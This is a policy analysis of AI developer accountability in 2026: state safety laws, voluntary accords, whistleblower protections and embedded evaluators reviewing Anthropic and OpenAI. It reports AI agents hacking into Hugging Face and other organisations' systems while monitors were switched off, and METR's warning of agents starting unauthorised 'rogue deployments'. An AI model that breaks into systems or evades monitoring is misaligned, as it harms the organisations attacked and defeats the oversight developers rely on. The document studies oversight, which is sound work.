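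Amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. New York also cut its maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $30 million would be six hours of Anthropic's revenue, so restoring the original figures wouldn't change the incentive much. A fine set as a percentage of turnover would change it more, because the fine would grow with the company.

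Besides exposing a developer to a fine, a finding that it broke its own framework would embarrass it in front of customers and could help an injured person prove negligence. These further consequences may be the best reason to expect companies to take SB 53 seriously.

### The incident that SB 53 missed

SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. A developer has to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

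- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophe happens, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

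The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the last could apply. OpenAI could have argued that its agents had evaded their restrictions without deceiving anyone, or that they hadn't made a catastrophe more likely. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the company said on 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' misbehaviour. Evidently, many incidents can happen without meeting the legal definition of a critical incident.

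The first item has a more serious gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the company wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. By then the thief could have passed on the weights, and defenders would have lost the warning they needed most. New York's law uses the same definition. The EU's code of practice is better because it asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including theft of weights, within five days.

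According to the California Assembly's analysis, amendments had limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm". This spares companies from reporting every minor failure, but a regulator most needs to hear about near misses, because it can still act on them. OpenAI now seems to agree with part of this view. In August it asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

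### Enforcement so far

No developer appears to have paid a fine under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company itself had rated a high risk for hacking. According to the group, OpenAI's framework at the time required safeguards against such a model misbehaving on its own, and the company hadn't applied them. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Companies that write their own frameworks can also give the most authoritative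 account of what the wording was meant to require.

California's investigation of OpenAI has gone further. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a subpoena for information about the company's incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026). His November suit for public nuisance and deception did not require a frontier AI law. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, was likely to escalate its inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

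The federal government could also weaken the state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome, and DWT thinks California's and New York's could be prime targets. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress hasn't passed any of its own proposals, so a successful challenge could leave American developers with almost no binding safety rules written for them.

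### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the president signed a voluntary agreement with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Trump published the agreement as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, so that is the better name to use. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the fullest account of the text, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Reports differ on whether the agreement is one page or two, apparently because the second page contains only signatures.

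Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
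4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

If OpenAI had followed the first two layers properly in July, somebody would probably have noticed that the monitors weren't running on its hacking tests. The accord also covers training, whereas many proposals apply only once a model is released.

The accord's weak point is its auditing. Each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. The findings go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require disclosure to the government or the public. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but a public body inspects those auditors and can punish them for bad work. California may be moving towards something similar for AI. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and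 Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a framework for state-recognised auditing, including independent verification organisations.

No regulator enforces the accord, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He also told reporters that the models' complexity made them very hard for outsiders to examine, which doesn't fit well with the accord's requirement for an outside examination.

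The companies did much to shape their own obligations. Duball, citing Semafor, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated an early version of the accord before the meeting. An OpenAI executive said afterwards that the signatories would have to make the commitments more specific. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as already a success (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories accept in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, but for now the accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

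A public promise can still have legal effects. If a company told customers that independent auditors had approved its controls when they hadn't, a state could sue it for deception. But the suit would punish the false statement, not the missing controls, so a company that said very little would be fairly safe from such suits.

### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the pledge sets no deadlines or common limit on risk.

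Shared alerts could help a good deal, because the next victim of a rogue agent may be in another country. They would also address part of the problem at Hugging Face, which spent days not knowing whose model had attacked it. But the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so a company under pressure to compete could reasonably complain that its rivals had promised less.

### Whether companies keep their promises

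The 2026 agreements are too new to judge, but researchers have assessed an earlier set of promises. In 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined them by 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

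The companies scored worst on the commitment that matters most for keeping capabilities away from intruders, which was to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect their unreleased model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would get zero. Companies also have a decent reason to say little, because a detailed description of their defences would help a thief. The low scores therefore show that the public couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept their promise, two years after they began making it, but not that the weights were badly protected. A regulator or auditor could check the defences in private, but none of the 2023 commitments required this.

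High scores call for similar caution. OpenAI scored highest in 2025, and a year later its agents broke into Hugging Face. Good disclosure makes a company easier to judge, but it doesn't guarantee that staff will switch on the monitors.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google joined other developers in promising to be open about how they assess the dangers of their models. In March 2025 it gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published a safety report about three weeks later. TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its promise. Google said it was honouring its commitments. SB 53 would now require it to publish the report no later than the release, so even a light law can settle a dispute that a pledge leaves open.

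### Weaker safety frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic's policy sets out levels of protection that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In May 2025, about a week before first applying the third level to a model, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that its safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Yet insiders are one of the hardest threats to stop, as the Mythos leak later suggested.

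In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was relaxing its requirements, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the company no longer thought it sensible to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. It instead promised regular reports on risk and said it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the danger was significant.

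Both companies explained these retreats by pointing to their rivals. The argument has some merit, because a careful developer that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But a promise that lapses under competition fails when the public needs it most. This is a good reason for a law that binds every developer at once, and the companies' own explanations support it.

SB 53 wouldn't have prevented any of these changes, because it lets a large developer make material changes to its framework as long as it publishes them, with a justification, within 30 days. The law may encourage vaguer frameworks, because a company can be fined for breaking a strict promise but not for replacing it with a loose one. Legislators could fix this by setting minimum standards for every framework.

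Frameworks can also become stricter. OpenAI added monitoring rules after July and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's standards. Voluntary standards can evidently affect decisions while the people who wrote them still believe in them.

### The case for light rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives the most careful defence of laws like SB 53. It argues that frontier companies have much of the technical expertise, and that AI changes so quickly that an early rule might lock in a policy that doesn't work. But waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper proposes letting companies design their own safety practices, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. The evidence would then help legislators write better rules. AEI similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for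 a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

This argument has some merit. A law written in 2023 might have focused on chatbots giving bad advice and included no useful rules for agents leaving one another messages on a German wiki. Detailed rules also cost small developers more relative to their size, which could concentrate control even further.

But SB 53 is a light law, and legislators still failed to anticipate the first major incident. They fixed the definition of a reportable incident in the statute, and the Office of Emergency Services can't change it. New York's approach seems better because its regulator can adopt new rules as the technology changes. If the technology moves too fast for statutes, it makes sense to let a competent agency update the details.

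The point about expertise is also weaker than it looks, because disclosure still requires experts to judge whether a company's risk assessment is any good. Governments can hire such people. Britain's AI Security Institute built a test network that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to beat, and one of Ziosi's co-authors has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. But two other contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, so governments have to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies. Charging developers for their own supervision, as New York will, should help.

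Supporters of light rules would presumably accept some of this. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. So far, the state has trusted developers much more than it has checked on them.

### How accountable this makes developers

Of the three requirements for accountability, the laws do best at giving developers someone to answer to. California's attorney general, New York's financial regulator and the European Commission are independent of the companies and can question them. Under the accord, a company answers to a committee of its own board, whose members owe their duties mainly to the company. Nobody has the job of questioning a company that ignores the Paris Call.

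Regulators' access to information is weaker everywhere. The Commission can ask for access to a model and test it, but California mostly depends on what developers choose to report about themselves. The state can punish a materially false statement, although a company has a defence if it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Omissions are harder to detect. Bonta's subpoena could force OpenAI to reveal more, but he issued it after the break-in was already widely known.

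The fines in California and New York are too small to matter much to the largest developers. The EU's fines are large enough, but nobody yet knows whether the Commission would impose them on an American company. The US government has shown that it will defend its AI industry, and a regulator that fears retaliation may accept a promise to do better instead of imposing a fine.

These rules and pledges address accidents and misuse by outsiders much more than abuse of power by the developers themselves. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model might help cause mass casualties or $1 billion in property damage by assisting with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control. A chief executive who used a model to manipulate an election would probably cause neither kind of harm. The law also excludes the federal government's lawful activities.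 The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes harm to society as a whole. But someone planning to seize power could keep the model off the European market, and the Commission would then have little reason to look at it.

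## Staff, the press and outside evaluators

An executive who hid a dangerous use of a model from regulators would still have to hide it from colleagues. Employees see the tests and the internal models before anyone else does. Their knowledge constrains the company if somebody can reveal it safely and the company then stands to lose staff, customers or political support unless it changes. Discovery, safe disclosure and an effective penalty are all necessary, so if each had an even chance, scrutiny would stop a dangerous practice only one time in eight.

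### Resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

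Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". So at least one senior employee felt able to say this in public while keeping his job, though a junior employee with a less sympathetic manager might not.

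David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's opinion deserves particular attention because outsiders rely on those reports to judge the company's models. His complaint also fits what happened in May, when some OpenAI staff noticed agents misbehaving and the company failed to act.

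A resignation statement gives outsiders an informed opinion but usually little evidence they can check. Regulators and reporters can still use it to work out whom to question.

On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to quit. Losing enough skilled researchers would probably hurt a developer more than a fine worth 12 minutes' revenue. But people who leave can no longer see what the company is doing. If 50 employees would recognise a dangerous use of a model, and each independently had a 2% chance of reporting it publicly, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%. If half of them left, it would fall to about 40%, and probably lower in practice, because the people most willing to speak are also the most likely to go.

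Bengio's advice therefore makes more sense for people who make models more capable, as Coxon did, than for people who monitor how the company uses them. Staff can also talk to reporters without resigning. Axios's November report on unreleased models described the fears of many people still working at the companies.

### Whistleblowers and confidentiality

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within about a week the company was releasing former employees from the promise.

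The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to raise concerns. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Those employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and normally pass its reports to officers and directors at least every three months. A report that reached the board might give shareholders the "red flag" they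 need for an oversight suit.

The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably included Robinson but may not have included Coxon, who worked on pretraining. It doesn't cover disclosures to the press. It also uses the law's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who caught an executive using a model to manipulate an election would have to rely on other laws. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, but giving a model a secret loyalty might not break any law.

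Anthropic's stock-market listing gave its employees some further protection, because federal law shields staff of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud. An employee who thought the company was misleading investors about safety could use this protection. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, can even protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But relatively few of the people who train frontier models work in the EU.

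Confidentiality agreements also have a legitimate purpose. Details of how a company protects its weights, or of how to defeat a model's safeguards, could help the intruders whom restriction is meant to keep out. An employee may therefore be unable to publish evidence of one danger without creating another. The natural solution is to show the evidence to a trusted outsider, who can publish a conclusion without the sensitive details. Embedded evaluators have roughly this role.

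### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test models mainly once they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depended on whether anyone had switched on the monitors, and testing the model alone can't reveal that. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

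Anthropic promised this in September and announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR staff have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

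Altman had pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. The other two evaluators are METR and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models.

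| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to the September pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | No veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redactions | Preset categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information |

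NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He praised the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge, though it may have met its weaker commitment to outside auditors under the White House accord.

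The difference matters most for misconduct nobody expects. An evaluator allowed to examine only alignment tests could do excellent work and never learn that an executive was using an unmonitored model. OpenAI does benefit from using four organisations, because they are less likely to share the same blind spots or friendships with staff. Apollo also secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers should be able to tell what it wasn't allowed to examine.

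### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It claims that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment was very unlikely, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment was low. Engineered misalignment presumably includes the secret loyalties that worry Forethought.

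METR published its review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

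The private version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report could therefore have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring. If METR is right that the models' limited ability was the main protection, the reassurance will also weaken as the models improve.

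That review was fairly light and relied only on the report. METR then published a much closer study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

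Outsiders can't easily check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, the company could redact anything that wasn't already public, rather than only material in the preset categories it announced in October. METR could still say that redactions had happened and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

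Anthropic was also less certain in its private risk report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the company told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

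The public statement wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was some way off. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without access to the private report, outsiders would have had little basis for saying so.

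### Whether evaluators can afford to criticise

Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't make them leave. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed the kind of ties that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees.

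The complaint about size is partly right. While investigating break-ins by its models, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and an automated scan picked out 9.2 million for closer inspection. If METR's six staff each read one transcript a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reading those 9.2 million would take nearly 13 years. The staff have to depend on AI to search the material, and often on the company to tell them where it is.

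Money is less of a problem for METR than for ordinary auditors. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free use of their models. It depends on the companies mainly for access, without which it would have little to evaluate.

METR has been unusually frank about the effects of that dependence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it examine their strongest internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report says that the need for good relationships affected how METR designed the exercise. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. METR was also selective about which redactions it challenged, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant to its main findings.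 Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but an evaluator with no relationships to protect would presumably have left out fewer.

The defence is that METR published anyway. No company could veto the spring report, and Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under the October terms. METR has already used this freedom to contradict Anthropic on an important point. It said the company's models may have crossed a warning threshold, which an evaluator that cared only about keeping its access would have left out.

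Anthropic had a veto over the review of 20 October but let it appear without redactions, so a ban on vetoes may not explain everything. Blocking the review would have embarrassed Anthropic, which had just advertised its openness. A developer that had made no such promises would have less to lose by blocking a review, so a guaranteed right to publish matters more at the companies least inclined to grant it.

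Publication without a veto therefore limits what a developer can claim about its models much more than how it uses them. In the same report, published in May, METR warned that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission. It expected these to become harder to stop within months. OpenAI had taken part in the exercise, but in July it was still running its hacking tests without the monitors that might have caught its agents.

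If the law required companies to give evaluators access, evaluators would depend on those companies much less. Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December on what governments could do about evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes. The most useful change would be a rule against companies expelling evaluators for unwelcome findings.

### Ratings and public opinion

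The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers. Grades are easier to follow than METR's reviews, which most people will never read. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

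The ranking gives companies a reason to publish more, because the graders rely heavily on public information. But, like the scores for the 2023 White House commitments, the grades can't reflect what a company hides or forgets to do. The low marks don't appear to have hurt the leading companies much, since all of them have kept training larger models.

The public is sympathetic to stricter control. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that most American adults held that view. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but 62% also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

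Public opinion constrains a developer only if people act on it. Customers who distrust a company may still use its model if it is the best available, and voters who want regulation usually care more about other issues. Public support for regulation has not yet produced a federal law. Politicians may also prefer pledges, which let them respond to public worry without binding anyone.

### What scrutiny has changed

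Companies change for many reasons and seldom say that a critic forced them to. The best evidence that criticism led to a change is that the change reverses exactly what critics had exposed, or that the company itself attributes it to outsiders.

OpenAI's agreements with departing employees are a clear example. The company had used them for years and dropped them within days of the Vox report. The report exposed a particular practice, and staff and the public could see whether the company ended it. Similarly, Anthropic decided two days after launching Fable 5 to make the model's hidden switch to a weaker one visible.

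Preparing for an outside evaluation can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering transcripts to give METR, the company found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

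The influence is harder to establish in other cases. Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from the statement. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October Amodei accepted AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of the letter and agreed that the company could have handled it better. Outside pressure probably contributed to the retreat, but Anthropic may also have learned more about the incidents.

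Several larger decisions came after criticism but may not have been caused by it. Altman promised embedded evaluators four days after Coxon resigned, but Mowshowitz describes the promise as a response to Anthropic's. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while Congress and the press were watching it closely, but its safety chief attributed the decision to test results. Anthropic delayed its training run after a season of resignations and warnings, but Amodei had already been arguing for a slower pace and said no incident had prompted the delay.

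The clearest successes, such as getting a company to rewrite a contract or search old transcripts, required a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a model. Staff pressure may well have influenced decisions that involved larger sacrifices, but that would have happened in meetings outsiders didn't attend. Evaluators with employee-like access might now be able to find out whether it did, if staff tell them why a plan changed and the company doesn't redact the answer.
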